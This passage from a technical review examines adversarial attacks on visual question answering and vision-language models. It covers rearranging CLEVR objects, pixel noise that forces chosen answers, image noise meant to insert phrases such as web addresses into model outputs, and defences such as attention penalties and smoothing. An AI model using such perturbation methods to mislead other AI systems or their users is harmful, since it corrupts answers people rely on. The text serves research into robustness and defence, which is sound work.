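Mouselinos and colleagues also checked the scenes with Slot Attention, a separate network that picks out the objects in a picture, and a classifier for each object's colour, shape, size and material. In every pair of scenes, they found the same number of objects with the same properties before and after the attack. This makes it unlikely that the adversary succeeds by creating pictures that are hard to see. But the test leaves out position, the only thing the adversary changes, and the attacked models may perceive the scenes differently from Slot Attention.

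The State-Input Transformer provides better evidence of reasoning errors. It receives every object's exact position and properties, so errors in perception can't explain why the adversary still overturned 7.7% of its answers in games of ten. The adversary tended to push the objects close together, so the model may have trouble comparing nearly equal positions. Across the models, questions about counting and existence were the most vulnerable, which Mouselinos and colleagues attribute to the number of reasoning steps these questions involve.

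They also showed people 20 examples, each with a question and the pictures before and after the moves. Participants recognised 91% of the cases in which the correct answer had stayed the same and 95% of those in which it had changed. All the cases with unchanged answers had fooled models. The experiment was small, but it suggests that the rearranged scenes are not much harder for people than ordinary CLEVR scenes.

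### From rendered scenes to real rooms

Mouselinos and colleagues write that their results have "real-world ramifications", because robots might also be vulnerable to someone moving the objects in a room. Their conference slides give the example of a robot assistant told to pick up a sphere, then mention self-driving cars and medical robots. The thesis goes further and describes dramatic collapses in performance "in real-world scenarios".

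The experiments show that seven models trained on CLEVR give wrong answers about some rendered scenes in which the correct answer hasn't changed. They include no robots or questions about photographs. The claim about robots also requires that models trained to work with real scenes have similar weaknesses, that an attacker can find them, and that the wrong answer leads to a wrong action. The paper acknowledges that learning from real-world data might be somewhat more efficient, which would make the first condition less likely to hold.

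The paper's own evidence makes the second step doubtful. An attacker in a real room has no scene graph and can't try out thousands of arrangements on the robot without being noticed. The version of the adversary that looked at pictures is closer to this situation. In games of ten, it lowered FiLM's accuracy by 2.6%, compared with 12.7% for the version with the scene graph, and it didn't lower the accuracy of TbD or MDETR. An attacker could perhaps rehearse on a simulated copy of the room, but the arrangement would then have to work in both the copy and the real room. Accidental rearrangement, such as children leaving toys on the floor, is closer to the random program, which hardly fooled the models if its figures are right.

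The changes in the attack by Zeng and colleagues are so small that, in their view, making them would in theory take a finely controlled robot. They acknowledge that their findings need testing in the real world.

Later work has attacked real scenes, but by changing the lighting instead of moving objects. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) used a flashlight, a coloured plastic sheet and a paper cutout to project a triangle of light into a scene. Several vision-language models that had correctly answered questions such as "What is on the wooden table?" then gave wrong answers. This supports the idea that changes to a real scene can mislead a model, at least when the lighting changes.

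In *EnvTrap*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026) rearranged objects so that a previously safe action became dangerous, for example by placing something heavy on top of the object a robot was meant to remove. Robots in simulation and in the real world often carried out the action anyway. In *Measuring CLEVRness*, by contrast, the model changes its answer even though the correct answer stays the same.

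## The same kinds of attack on photographs

The earliest attacks on VQA models used photographs. In *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, Xu, Chen and colleagues added noise to whole photographs to make a model give an answer they had chosen. They believed that nobody had attacked vision-language models before. They tested two VQA models, MCB and N2NMN. MCB, which won the 2016 VQA challenge, uses the same network for every question and in effect multiplies each feature of the image by each feature of the question. N2NMN assembles a new layout for each question, and Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether this would help it resist attacks better than MCB.

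Write x′ for the attacked photograph, t for the target answer, p for the answer the model currently gives, and d for the root-mean-square change to the pixels, in brightness levels out of 255. Leaving out a constant, the attacker takes gradient steps to reduce

loss(x′, q, t) − loss(x′, q, p) + 10 · max(0, d − 18).

The first term falls as the target becomes more probable. The second makes the current answer less probable, and becomes zero once the model gives the target. The third is zero until the change comes close to the budget of 20 levels, so the attacker does not try to make faint noise even fainter. The average change in the experiments was below 10 levels, but individual pixels may change by much more because the budget limits only the average.

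### Success rates against MCB and N2NMN

Xu and colleagues built several sets of targets. Each target combines a photograph, a question and the answer the attacker wants. The rates for VQA-A are averages over its five photographs.

| Set | How they chose the targets | Items | MCB | N2NMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | By hand: a plausible wrong answer to a question that both models answer correctly | 100 | 100% | 100% |
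| VQA-A | 6,000 question-answer pairs from the dataset, each tried on the same five photographs | 30,000 | 94.9% | 95.3% |
| VQA-B | 10 question-answer pairs, each tried on 5,000 photographs | 50,000 | 9 of 10 pairs always work | 9 of 10 pairs always work |
| Non-Sense | 100 questions, each with an answer of the wrong kind, tried on five photographs | 500 | 7.8% | 4.6% |

The Gold set fits the definition of an adversarial example best, because both models answered correctly before the attack and the target answer is wrong. The set is small, so the true rates could be a few points below 100%.

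The questions in VQA-A and VQA-B come from other photographs, so one item may ask "Where is the boy's shadow?" about a picture without a boy. Such a question has no correct answer for an attack to overturn. Other items need no attack, since a model will answer "no" to "Is it raining?" about many photographs anyway. The 95% is therefore best read as the share of answers that an attacker can get out of the model, whatever the picture shows.

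On VQA-B, the success of an attack depended little on the photograph. Attacks succeeded on all 5,000 photographs for nine of the ten question-answer pairs and failed on all of them for the tenth. For N2NMN, the tenth pair was the question "Who manufactured this plane?" with the answer "japan".

Xu and colleagues conclude that N2NMN is somewhat more robust than MCB. The success rates don't support this, since the attack on VQA-A worked slightly more often against N2NMN. Their conclusion rests mainly on how confident the models were. N2NMN still gave the target answer, but usually with a lower probability than MCB did.

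Noise made for one model also worked on the other fairly often. Of the 100 adversarial photographs from the Gold set made against MCB, 79 also produced the target answer in N2NMN. Of the 100 made against N2NMN, 60 also worked on MCB. Xu and colleagues think this is because both models take their image features from the same pretrained network, ResNet-152. An attacker without access to a model's weights may therefore only need to know which vision network it uses.

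### Answers that don't suit the question

The attack nearly always failed when the target was the wrong kind of answer for the question, such as a colour for a "how many" question. In one example, the question was "What animal is next to the man?" and the target was "partly". The noise disrupted MCB's predictions, but the most probable answer afterwards was "yes", at only 4.2%, rather than "partly".

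The CLEVR experiments by Chaturvedi and Garain show a similar pattern, although their noise was only on the background:

| Model and images | Target suits the question | Target is the wrong kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| MCB, photographs | 100% of 100 | 7.8% of 500 |
| N2NMN, photographs | 100% of 100 | 4.6% of 500 |
| MAC, CLEVR | 100% of 1,000 | 73.9% of 1,000 |
| N2NMN, CLEVR | 100% of 1,000 | 22.3% of 1,000 |

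On photographs, the attacker could change every pixel and still succeeded less often with unsuitable targets. According to *Supplemental material to “Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism”*, VQA models for photographs typically choose among the 3,000 most frequent answers, compared with 28 for CLEVR. The number of possible answers can't fully explain the result, because it was just as large for suitable targets, and attacks with those succeeded every time in the Gold set.

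Xu and colleagues attribute the failures to what they call the language prior. During training, a model learns which answers are likely for which questions, and it is hard to make the model give an unlikely answer by adding noise to the image. To test this, they asked both models "What sport is this?" about 5,000 photographs and counted the answers. Any answer that a model gave at least once could also be produced by an attack on a photograph they had picked, and more frequent answers tended to reach higher probabilities. N2NMN gave fewer different answers than MCB, and many of MCB's answers had nothing to do with the question. Xu and colleagues think that N2NMN's layouts, which depend on the question, filter out irrelevant answers.

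This only partly matches the explanation suggested earlier for N2NMN on CLEVR, that most of its answer modules learn to give just one kind of answer. Both explanations trace the resistance to training, in which certain answers never go with certain questions. But MCB resisted 92.2% of the attempts to push it towards the wrong kind of answer, while MAC resisted only 26.1%, and separate modules can't explain that difference because neither model has them. The modules may well account for the gap between N2NMN and MAC on CLEVR, but on photographs MCB and N2NMN must owe most of their resistance to something they have in common.

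One possibility is that both multiply image features by question features, so the question can lower the scores of whole groups of answers. MAC's final classifier receives the question and the memory side by side, which may give the question less control. Another possibility is that the difference comes from the training data. Each of CLEVR's 28 answers is correct for many questions, whereas in training data for photographs, an answer like "silver" may be correct for only a few kinds of question. Training MCB on CLEVR and repeating the attack would help distinguish these explanations.

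The language prior also explains why some attacks fail even when the target answer is of the right kind. "Japan" is a reasonable kind of answer to the question about the plane, but it never worked as a target against N2NMN. Xu and colleagues found that question-answer pairs that resisted attack in this way tended to be rare in the training data. CLEVR's generator keeps the answers within each question family about equally frequent, so few answers that suit a question are rare. This may be why targets of the right kind always worked on CLEVR but failed about 5% of the time in VQA-A.

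The difference between MCB and N2NMN on unsuitable targets, 39 successes against 23, is too small to support a conclusion. Each question appears with five photographs, and success depends mostly on the question and the target, so about three questions could account for the gap.

### Attacks and defences aimed at attention

In the examples that Xu and colleagues show, the attention maps of both models, MCB and N2NMN, moved to the wrong objects under attack. Both models attended to a stop sign when they identified it correctly. Under attack, they attended to a street sign and answered that it was a one-way sign. In another photograph, attention moved from the rail tracks to windows that resemble those of a bus. Xu and colleagues selected these examples and did not swap the attention maps to test whether the new attention caused the new answers.

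An attack can also succeed without moving the model's focus. Xu and colleagues attacked DenseCap, which marks regions of a photograph and writes a caption for each, using noise designed to leave those regions unchanged. They tried each of five target captions on 1,000 photographs. In all but 17 of the 5,000 cases, at least one of the model's top five captions resembled the target, by a fairly lenient measure. In one picture, the model still found the plates but labelled each one "a window on a building".

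Sharma, Kalra and colleagues (2018), in *Attend and Attack*, trained a network that takes the image features a VQA model attends to and outputs noise for the whole photograph. This untargeted attack lowered the VQA model's accuracy from 61.1% to 33.4%, while ordinary repeated gradient steps lowered it to 40.8%. Colour questions were the easiest to attack, with accuracy falling from 62.3% to 12.8%. Accuracy on counting questions hardly changed, from 31.7% to 30.9%, but the model got most of these wrong to begin with. If its correct counts often came from guessing a common number, noise in the image would not affect them. The breakdown by question type needs caution, because no mixture of the types reproduces the overall accuracies for all the attacks listed.

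The same research group then tried to protect the maps. In *Induced Attention Invariance* (2019), Sharma, Kalra and Morency added a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ · average of ‖∂A/∂x‖².

Here A is the attention scores before the softmax and x is the image, so the penalty is large when small changes to the pixels would change the attention a lot. They tested three models on VQA v2.0 with three gradient attacks. The loss in accuracy under attack is relative to each model's clean accuracy and averaged over the attacks.

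| Model | Clean accuracy without and with the penalty | Accuracy lost under attack without and with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Show, Ask, Attend and Answer | 60.1% / 59.3% | 28.0% / 12.1% |
| Attention on Attention | 64.5% / 63.8% | 24.9% / 11.8% |
| Bilinear Attention Network | 70.1% / 69.5% | 18.2% / 8.4% |

The penalty roughly halved the damage and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. However, all three attacks follow the gradient, and the penalty makes part of that gradient smaller, so harmful noise might still exist that these attacks no longer find. The result also does not prove that attention was the weak point, since the penalty probably makes the features from which the model computes its attention less sensitive to noise as well.

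### Replacing objects that don't matter

The attack on photographs that most resembles background noise changes whole objects. *SwapMix* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses GQA, a dataset that applies some of CLEVR's methods to photographs. Its training and validation sets contain 82,383 photographs and about 1.08 million generated questions. Each photograph has a scene graph, and each question has a list of reasoning steps and the objects each step selects. For "What color is the statue in front of the trees?", the steps find the trees, then the statue in front of them, then its colour. *SwapMix* treats any object that no step selects as irrelevant.

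The attacked models receive a photograph as a list of feature vectors, one for each object a detector finds. SwapMix replaces the vector of one irrelevant object with that of another object from the dataset. The new object may belong to a similar class (a car for a bus) or to the same class with different attributes (a yellow bus for a red one). Gupta and colleagues tried ten replacements of each kind for every irrelevant object, one at a time. If any replacement changed a correct answer, they counted that answer as dependent on context.

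By this measure, context changed 45.05% of the correct answers given by MCAN, an attention-based model. MCAN answered 70.55% of questions correctly before the swaps and 38.77% correctly through every swap. In one example, replacing a tennis ball with a football changed the model's answer about the colour of a woman's dress. In another, when a signboard changed from blue to green, the model's answer about the colour of someone's shorts also changed to green.

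The 45% is the worst result of a long search. SwapMix can make up to 200 tries on a photograph with ten irrelevant objects. The figure drops from 45% to 38.1% with half as many replacements per object, and to 40.3% if the search uses only classes similar to the original object and doesn't add random ones when there are too few similar classes.

Gupta and colleagues then trained MCAN with what they call perfect sight, giving it the class, attributes and position that people had recorded for each object instead of the detector's features. Its accuracy rose to 90.34%, and the swaps changed only 16.40% of its correct answers. They conclude that much of the dependence on context comes from imperfect vision. When the detector's features don't represent the dress clearly, the rest of the picture can provide clues to the answer.

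Overlap between the detector's boxes complicates this comparison. The box around a "tennis ball" may include some of the dress, and replacing its features would then remove real evidence, which can't happen with the recorded descriptions. Part of the drop from 45% to 16% may therefore reflect a cleaner definition of "irrelevant" rather than better vision.

Replacing an object can also change the correct answer. If a picture contains no car, turning a bus into a car changes the correct answer to "Is there a car?" from no to yes. An experimenter could catch such cases by rerunning the reasoning steps on the edited scene graph, but this is reliable only to the extent that the annotators recorded everything in the photograph.

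LXMERT, a model pretrained on a large collection of images and text, seemed much more robust because only 10.10% of its correct answers changed, but its pretraining had included the validation photographs. With perfect sight, 18.85% changed, slightly more than for MCAN.

SwapMix and background noise expose different weaknesses. Noise on CLEVR's floor can alter the features of a nearby object, whereas SwapMix leaves the features of the relevant objects unchanged. Its errors must therefore arise later, when the model combines the objects with each other and with the question. SwapMix also makes much larger changes than faint noise does, and it doesn't use a gradient to optimise them, so its 45% and the 100% on CLEVR do not measure the same effect.

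### Small pixel noise against current models

The general vision-language models of 2026 are no less vulnerable to small pixel noise than their predecessors. *SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026) attacked three open models with white-box access and untargeted gradient steps, changing each pixel by at most two or four brightness levels out of 255. For each dataset, the researchers took 500 random images, attacked each up to five times with a different reference answer each time, and kept the lowest score. The questions in TextVQA are about writing in photographs.

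| Model | VQA v2.0, clean | Two levels | Four levels | TextVQA, clean | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 76.4% | 36.3% | 30.3% | 48.6% | 10.9% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 75.8% | 39.3% | 34.1% | 76.5% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 80.4% | 22.2% | 14.6% | 71.1% | 4.4% |

Qwen3.5-4B has the highest clean accuracy on VQA v2.0 and the lowest under attack. An attack of four levels also lowered LLaVA's score for captioning COCO photographs from 115.1 to 15.0 on CIDEr, which measures similarity to captions written by people. The clean scores come from the full evaluation sets and the scores under attack from 500 images, so the drops do not give the exact share of answers the attacks overturned, but they are far too large for sampling error to explain.

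Chen and colleagues also studied how such faint noise does so much damage. The difference between an original and an attacked image grows from layer to layer in the vision encoder. The encoder cuts each image into square patches, which in LLaVA are 14 pixels wide. Shifting an attacked image by three pixels weakened the attack considerably, but shifting it by 14 pixels weakened it much less. A 14-pixel shift keeps the same pixels together in each patch, so the noise's effect seems to depend on where each pixel falls within its patch.

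Their defence smooths the picture slightly and then shifts, rotates or rescales it. Under the four-level attack on VQA v2.0, this raises Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy from 14.6% to 73.6%. That attacker did not know about the defence. When Chen and colleagues designed attacks with the defence in mind, accuracy on TextVQA fell again, but less than it did with no defence.

### Disturbing an answer and choosing it

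An attack can lower a model's score by causing any wrong answer. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) measured separately how often noise changes a model's response and how often it produces the content the attacker wanted. They used seven target phrases, such as a web address or an advertisement, and seven images: three photographs and four screenshots or documents. The noise could change each pixel by up to 16 levels. They asked four small open models ordinary questions about the images and compared 6,615 pairs of responses, each pairing a response to the clean image with one to the attacked image.

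A text-similarity program counted 66.4% of the responses as changed. A language model acting as judge found some trace of the target in 50 of the 6,615 pairs (0.756%), and the target phrase itself in two. One of these came from a screenshot of program code, which the attacked model described as a web browser showing the target address. Such a target is probably easier to elicit with questions that ask for a transcription of text, much as "tennis" is easier to elicit with the question "What sport is this?"

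The 66.4% mostly reflects which models were chosen. Three models changed their responses in nearly every pair, while BLIP-2, which contributed exactly a third of the pairs, never did. The criterion for a change was also loose. The program counted every Qwen2-VL-2B response as changed, but the judge rated only 56.2% of those changes as substantial.

The tiny success rate for chosen content reflects this method more than targeted attacks in general. Liu and Lao first created one image for each target phrase and set of models, meant to work with any question. A separate network then converted it into noise for other pictures, and much of the target was lost. Xu and colleagues optimised the noise for one photograph and one question, and the model only had to give a single entry from a fixed list of answers. Even so, both studies found noise that disrupted a model without producing the chosen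 answer, so an attack study should report the rates of disruption and of chosen answers separately.

### Damage and difficulty without an attacker

Photographs can also be degraded without an attacker. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 49 kinds of corruption, most at three strengths, for a total of 133 settings. It tested eleven open models on multiple-choice questions from MMBench and MMMU-Pro, and based its main results on nine of the models. MMBench (869 questions in the sample) depends heavily on the image, while MMMU-Pro (532 questions) tests knowledge and reasoning in 30 subjects.

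How bad a picture looked was a poor predictor of how far the models' scores fell. On MMBench, strong darkening lowered scores by 1.6 percentage points on average, while mild glass blur, which is hard to notice, lowered them by 8.1. The largest drops, of up to 34 points, came from distorting or resampling the picture. Scores had less room to fall on MMMU-Pro. Removing the image lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's score from 88.4% to 40.2% on MMBench, but only from 31.5% to 24.4% on MMMU-Pro.

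Some of these corruptions can change the correct answer. Inverting the colours lowered scores by 10.1 points on MMBench and 1.4 on MMMU-Pro, and Saxena and colleagues infer that perception depends on absolute colour. But if a question asks for the colour of a car, inversion changes the car's colour while the answer key stays the same. Turning the picture upside down causes the same problem for questions about what is above what.

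Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, left the pixels of some photographs entirely alone and chose difficult ones. They evaluated 22 models on three kinds of image:

- pictures with misleading words, including 1,000 photographs of objects with a wrong label physically attached
- ImageNet-A, 7,500 photographs that people mostly recognise but that an older classifier got wrong
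- generated pictures of animals, from prompts that an algorithm had tuned to cause errors

Their most useful result concerns CLIP, a widely used vision-language model. Versions that other researchers had trained to withstand pixel noise did worse than ordinary CLIP at classifying naturally difficult images, scoring 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on the mislabelled objects. Training a model to withstand pixel noise evidently doesn't guarantee that it will handle unusual photographs well, and may make it worse at them.

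In question answering, accuracy also fell on all three kinds of image, and models built on SigLIP 2, a newer image encoder, were the most robust. GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers for ImageNet-A and the animal pictures, so some of the official answers may be wrong.

### What photographs add and what they cost

Some of these findings could not have come from CLEVR. Its objects carry no writing, so it can't be used to test whether a "dog" label misleads a model about a cat. An attack that works on CLEVR may also depend on the plain surfaces and background, whereas one that works on 5,000 different photographs probably doesn't depend much on any particular texture. Photographs are also closer to the pictures people submit, which may be blurred, badly lit or resized by an app. The shifts that Chen and colleagues tried suggest that even slight processing can spoil an attack's carefully tuned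 noise.

Open answers let an experimenter study false descriptions and inserted phrases, but they make success harder to define. Xu and colleagues had to count an attack as a failure when the model answered "left" instead of the target "to left", or "military" instead of "navy". A looser rule would accept these answers, but someone would then have to decide how close an answer must be to the target.

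The bigger drawback of photographs is losing control of the scene, since a photograph has neither an exact background nor a program that recomputes the answer. GQA reduces both problems but can't remove them, because its scene graphs describe existing photographs.

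## Why a finding on geometric scenes may fail on photographs

An attack study on CLEVR can report four kinds of finding, and some survive a move to photographs better than others:

- that a weakness exists, because some noise or some arrangement of the objects makes the model err
- how the attack works, for example by moving the attention from the green cube to the red one
- how often it works, such as on 223 of 1,000 pairs
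- that a defence stops it

Findings that a weakness exists have the best record of carrying over to photographs. For example, background noise fooled N2NMN on photographs as well as on SHAPES and CLEVR. However, Xu and colleagues had already fooled VQA models on photographs in 2017, so researchers could have predicted this result without CLEVR. A better test would be to look on photographs for a weakness that researchers found first on CLEVR, such as wrong answers after the objects move. Mouselinos and colleagues tested that weakness only on rendered scenes.

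Success rates carry over badly. Those of the background attack already differed a lot between SHAPES and CLEVR.

Explanations of how an attack works may carry over to photographs only in part. For example, N2NMN's separate answer modules may explain why it rarely gave answers of the wrong kind on CLEVR, but they can't explain why MCB resisted attacks aimed at such answers on photographs.

A finding that a defence works is also hard to carry over to photographs. It means that no perturbation within the budget gets past the defence, and a photograph may allow perturbations that a plain scene doesn't. Showing that a defence fails is different, because one successful perturbation is enough.

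Research outside the adversarial literature shows that an effect can keep its direction but change in size between synthetic scenes and photographs. In *Answer Them All! Toward Universal Visual Question Answering Models*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2019) trained their own model, RAMEN, on CLEVR and on VQA v2.0, then removed or simplified one part at a time. RAMEN combines the question with the features of each image region early, combines them again later, and collects the results with a recurrent network.

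| Change to RAMEN | Points of accuracy lost on CLEVR | Points lost on VQA v2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No early combination | 19.44 | 4.15 |
| Plain averaging instead of the recurrent network | 4.47 | 2.95 |
| No later combination | 0.29 | 0.32 |

The same part matters most on both CLEVR and photographs, but its importance is more than four times as great on CLEVR.

An attack could succeed on the same share of questions about CLEVR scenes and about photographs, but for different reasons. Nikolenko (2019), in *Synthetic Data for Deep Learning*, describes a similar case. Meister and Kondermann compared real video with carefully rendered video and found that motion estimation methods had about the same average error on both, but the errors occurred in different parts of the picture.

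### Where the image features come from

Many VQA models trained on CLEVR use an image encoder that was already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and only the later parts of the model learn from CLEVR. Others use a small encoder trained from scratch.

| Model | Images it answers questions about | Encoder | Images the encoder learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original neural module network | SHAPES | LeNet, a small convolutional network | SHAPES |
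| N2NMN | SHAPES | two convolutional layers | SHAPES |
| Relation Network | CLEVR | four convolutional layers | CLEVR |
| FiLM, trained from pixels | CLEVR | four convolutional layers | CLEVR |
| FiLM, standard version | CLEVR | ResNet-101 | photographs |
| IEP | CLEVR | ResNet-101 | photographs |
| MAC | CLEVR | ResNet-101 | photographs |
| N2NMN | CLEVR | VGG-16 | photographs |
| N2NMN, most accurate version | VQA photographs | ResNet-152 | photographs |

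The two SHAPES entries come from Andreas and colleagues and from Hu and colleagues. *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning* (Santoro, Raposo and colleagues, 2017) describes the Relation Network. *FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017) presents both versions of its model, and *DDRprog* (2018) confirms that IEP uses the same ImageNet features. Hudson and Manning describe MAC's encoder.

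The background attack on SHAPES therefore tested a small network that had never seen a photograph, whereas the CLEVR attacks tested encoders similar to those in photograph models of the time. If the noise exploits such an encoder, the CLEVR result should be relevant to photographs. The attacks by Xu and colleagues support this, since most of the noise they made against MCB also fooled N2NMN, which used the same pretrained network.

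However, two models with the same encoder may still have different weaknesses. According to *Found a Reason for me?* (2021), CLEVR's images have no visual overlap with any ImageNet category, so the encoder works on unfamiliar images. An attack on a photograph may exploit features that respond to fur or wheels, and a CLEVR scene of a rubber cube on a grey floor hardly activates those features. The parts of the model after the encoder are also trained separately on each dataset.

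How well an encoder transfers to new kinds of images depends on which of its outputs a model uses. Shrestha and colleagues found that an object detector trained on Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs, "did not transfer well to CLEVR", so they had to train another on CLEVR's objects. FiLM, by contrast, reaches 97.7% accuracy on CLEVR with fixed ResNet-101 features and a newly trained layer on top. General features can apparently distinguish cubes from spheres even when a detector trained on everyday objects transfers poorly.

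FiLM would also be a good model for testing the effect of the encoder. The version trained from pixels scores 97.6%, so a difference in clean accuracy would hardly complicate the comparison. An experimenter could attack both versions on the same CLEVR questions with the same budget. Because ResNet-101 is much deeper than the four-layer encoder trained from pixels, a third version with a ResNet-101 trained only on CLEVR would help to separate the effect of depth from that of training on photographs. The questions would also need sorting by type, because the two original versions differ in accuracy on some types, such as comparisons of numbers, where the version with photograph features scores 96.8% and the other 93.4%.

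General vision-language models avoid much of this problem because an experimenter can attack the same model, with the same weights, on both CLEVR scenes and photographs. However, many of these models make too many errors on unaltered CLEVR images for a clean comparison.

### Equal budgets on images of different sizes

Attack studies often limit the change to each pixel value, for example to 8/255. If an attacker changes all n values of an image by the full ε, the total change, measured by the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), is

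√(n · ε²) = ε√n.

With ε = 8/255, or about 0.0314, this gives:

| Image | Pixel values | Total (L2) change |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPES, 30 by 30 | 2,700 | 1.6 |
| CLEVR for the Relation Network, 128 by 128 | 49,152 | 7.0 |
| CLEVR for FiLM, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 12.2 |
| CLEVR for N2NMN, 480 by 320 | 460,800 | 21.3 |

The same per-pixel limit allows about thirteen times as much total change in N2NMN's CLEVR images as in SHAPES images, so attacks with the same limit are not equivalent across the two datasets.

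How much this matters depends on the model. In the simplified linear model from earlier, where the score for the correct answer minus that for a wrong one is a sum of pixel values with weights wᵢ, the attacker can lower this difference by at most

ε · Σ |wᵢ|.

If the weights have an average magnitude of 0.01, this comes to 0.85 for a SHAPES picture and 145 for the largest CLEVR picture.

But a model for larger pictures need not have weights of the same size. If a SHAPES picture is enlarged to 300 by 300 by turning each pixel into a block of 10 by 10 identical ones, a linear model can give the same scores with a hundredth of the old weight on each pixel. The sum of the absolute weights is unchanged, so a per-pixel budget of ε allows the same drop in the score, although the noise has ten times the L2 norm. An attacker with the old L2 budget could achieve only a tenth of the old drop.

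A larger picture becomes easier to attack if the model also learns to use fine detail that the small picture couldn't contain, because this can increase Σ|wᵢ|, the sum of the absolute weights. Size alone doesn't make it easier. For a real network, an experimenter can replace the weights with the gradient of the score difference at a given image, then compare ε · Σ|gradient| with the score difference, where ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. This is only an approximation, but it compares datasets more fairly than ε alone. Reporting the smallest ε that changes each answer would also help.

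Image size also affects the comparison with random noise. If all the weights have magnitude a, an attacker's noise changes the score by n · ε · a, while random signs mostly cancel out and typically change it by only √n · ε · a. The attacker's noise changes the score about 52 times as much as random noise on a SHAPES picture, and about 679 times as much on the largest CLEVR picture. So it is less surprising when random noise does no harm on a large photograph than on a small drawing.

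Studies should state whether they add the noise before or after the model resizes the image, because shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, which can cancel out some of the noise.

### Plain floors, few objects and short lists of answers

A plain background could make an attack easier or harder. An empty CLEVR floor has nearly the same features everywhere, so training on CLEVR gives a model few examples of background variation to ignore. A model trained on photographs has to handle cluttered backgrounds such as lawns, carpets and crowds. But a detailed background also gives an attacker existing patterns to exaggerate, and it can hide stronger noise from people.

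*Learning Dynamics of Attention* (2019) notes that CLEVR scenes contain few classes of objects but many objects of each class. Picking out one cube among several requires a description such as "the cube to the right of the sphere", which makes complicated questions possible. Questions in GQA, a dataset of photographs with generated questions, are far less complex. MAC needs only about two steps to reach its full accuracy on GQA, compared with about four on CLEVR. An attack that works by disrupting the third reasoning step may therefore apply to few questions about photographs.

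The number of possible answers also differs. Models for CLEVR choose among 28, while Shrestha and colleagues gave theirs 3,129 for VQA v2.0. Hudson and Manning count 1,878 in *GQA* (2019), the paper that introduced that dataset. A general vision-language model can write any answer. A longer list probably helps an untargeted attack, since any wrong answer will do and some will score almost as high as the correct one, as "navy" might when the answer is "blue". A targeted attack has to make its chosen answer score higher than all of these. Moving from CLEVR to photographs could therefore raise the success rate of untargeted attacks and lower that of targeted ones, even if the image features were equally vulnerable.

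GQA would allow a more exact version of the different-category attack on photographs, because its functional programs show what kind of answer each question needs. The attack would need a baseline, though, because even without an attack only 96.2% of MAC's answers are of the right kind, according to *GQA*.

An experimenter could change these differences one at a time to find out which of them matters. Nikolenko describes MPI-Sintel, a dataset made from an animated film, which contains the same scenes with different render settings so that researchers can see where a method fails. CLEVR's generator could render one scene graph with a plain floor, then with a carpet, then with blur and sensor noise from a real camera. The correct answers would stay the same. Camera flaws are worth including because simulating them in training data improved results on real images in motion estimation work that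 Nikolenko reports, although the scenes themselves didn't have to be realistic.

### Models that do well on one kind of image only

Shrestha and colleagues compared five existing models and RAMEN on photographs and on geometric scenes. Every model received features of image regions from a detector, with one detector for photographs and another for CLEVR. They trained each model anew for each dataset, so the results show whether a design works on both kinds of image, but not whether weights trained on one kind work on the other.

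| Model | CLEVR | VQA v2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| MAC | 98.00% | 54.35% |
| RAMEN | 96.92% | 65.96% |
| Relation Network | 95.97% | 60.96% |
| Bilinear Attention Network (BAN) | 90.79% | 67.39% |
| Bottom-Up and Top-Down (UpDn) | 80.04% | 64.55% |
| Question-Conditioned Graph (QCG) | 46.73% | 57.08% |

MAC is the best model on CLEVR and the worst on VQA v2.0. The rank correlation between the six models' results on the two datasets is −0.14, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order, so a model's rank on CLEVR barely predicts its rank on photographs. However, six models is a very small sample, and without MAC the correlation is 0.50.

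MAC may also have come last partly because of how Shrestha and colleagues adapted or trained it. *GQA* reports 68.3% for MAC when trained and tested on VQA photographs, which is 14 points above Shrestha and colleagues' figure. The two experiments may have used different test questions, but that is a large gap. By either figure, MAC does much worse on photographs than on CLEVR, but its rivals may do no better on photographs than it does.

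A different comparison within the same results suggests that some forms of robustness carry over better than accuracy. CLEVR-CoGenT tests new combinations of shape and colour, and C-VQA does something similar with photographs, for example by asking about red plates after training on green plates and red lights. Subtract each model's score on the new combinations from its score on a familiar test:

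| Model | Points lost from CoGenT condition A to B | Points lost from the first VQA dataset to C-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| BAN | 13.02 | 5.62 |
| Relation Network | 11.77 | 3.73 |
| UpDn | 10.25 | 3.61 |
| RAMEN | 7.67 | 3.06 |
| MAC | 7.63 | 3.09 |
| QCG | 6.18 | 3.45 |

Here the rank correlation is 0.77, but with only six models the agreement could be luck. Shrestha and colleagues write that MAC suffered the largest drop on C-VQA, but by their own figures BAN did. The familiar test and C-VQA also differ in more than their combinations, since the models had 2,185 possible answers for one and 1,000 for the other. None of this involves an attacker, but it suggests that anyone predicting robustness on photographs should compare losses as well as accuracies.

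The gap between CLEVR and GQA is more striking, because the two datasets generate their questions in similar ways. MAC scores 98.9% on CLEVR, where people score 92.6%, but only 54.1% on GQA, where people score 89.3%. GQA's questions are simpler, so longer chains of reasoning can't explain the drop. More likely causes are the difficulty of recognising objects in photographs and GQA's much larger vocabulary.

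Because MAC is much more accurate on CLEVR than on GQA, an attack has more room to lower its accuracy on CLEVR. A model given only the question scores 46.8% on CLEVR and 41.1% on GQA. If an attack merely made the image useless and MAC fell to those levels, it would lose 52 percentage points on CLEVR and 13 on GQA. A well-designed attack can push accuracy lower still, but a much smaller drop on GQA would not show that the model was more robust there.

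Results may also fail to carry over from one photograph dataset to another. MAC trained on VQA scored 39.8% on GQA, slightly less than a model trained on GQA that never sees the image, and reached 46.5% after further training on GQA. When MAC was trained on GQA and tested on VQA, it scored 52.1%, rising to 60.5% after further training on VQA. An attack success rate measured on VQA v2.0 may therefore be nearly as poor a guide to GQA as one measured on CLEVR.

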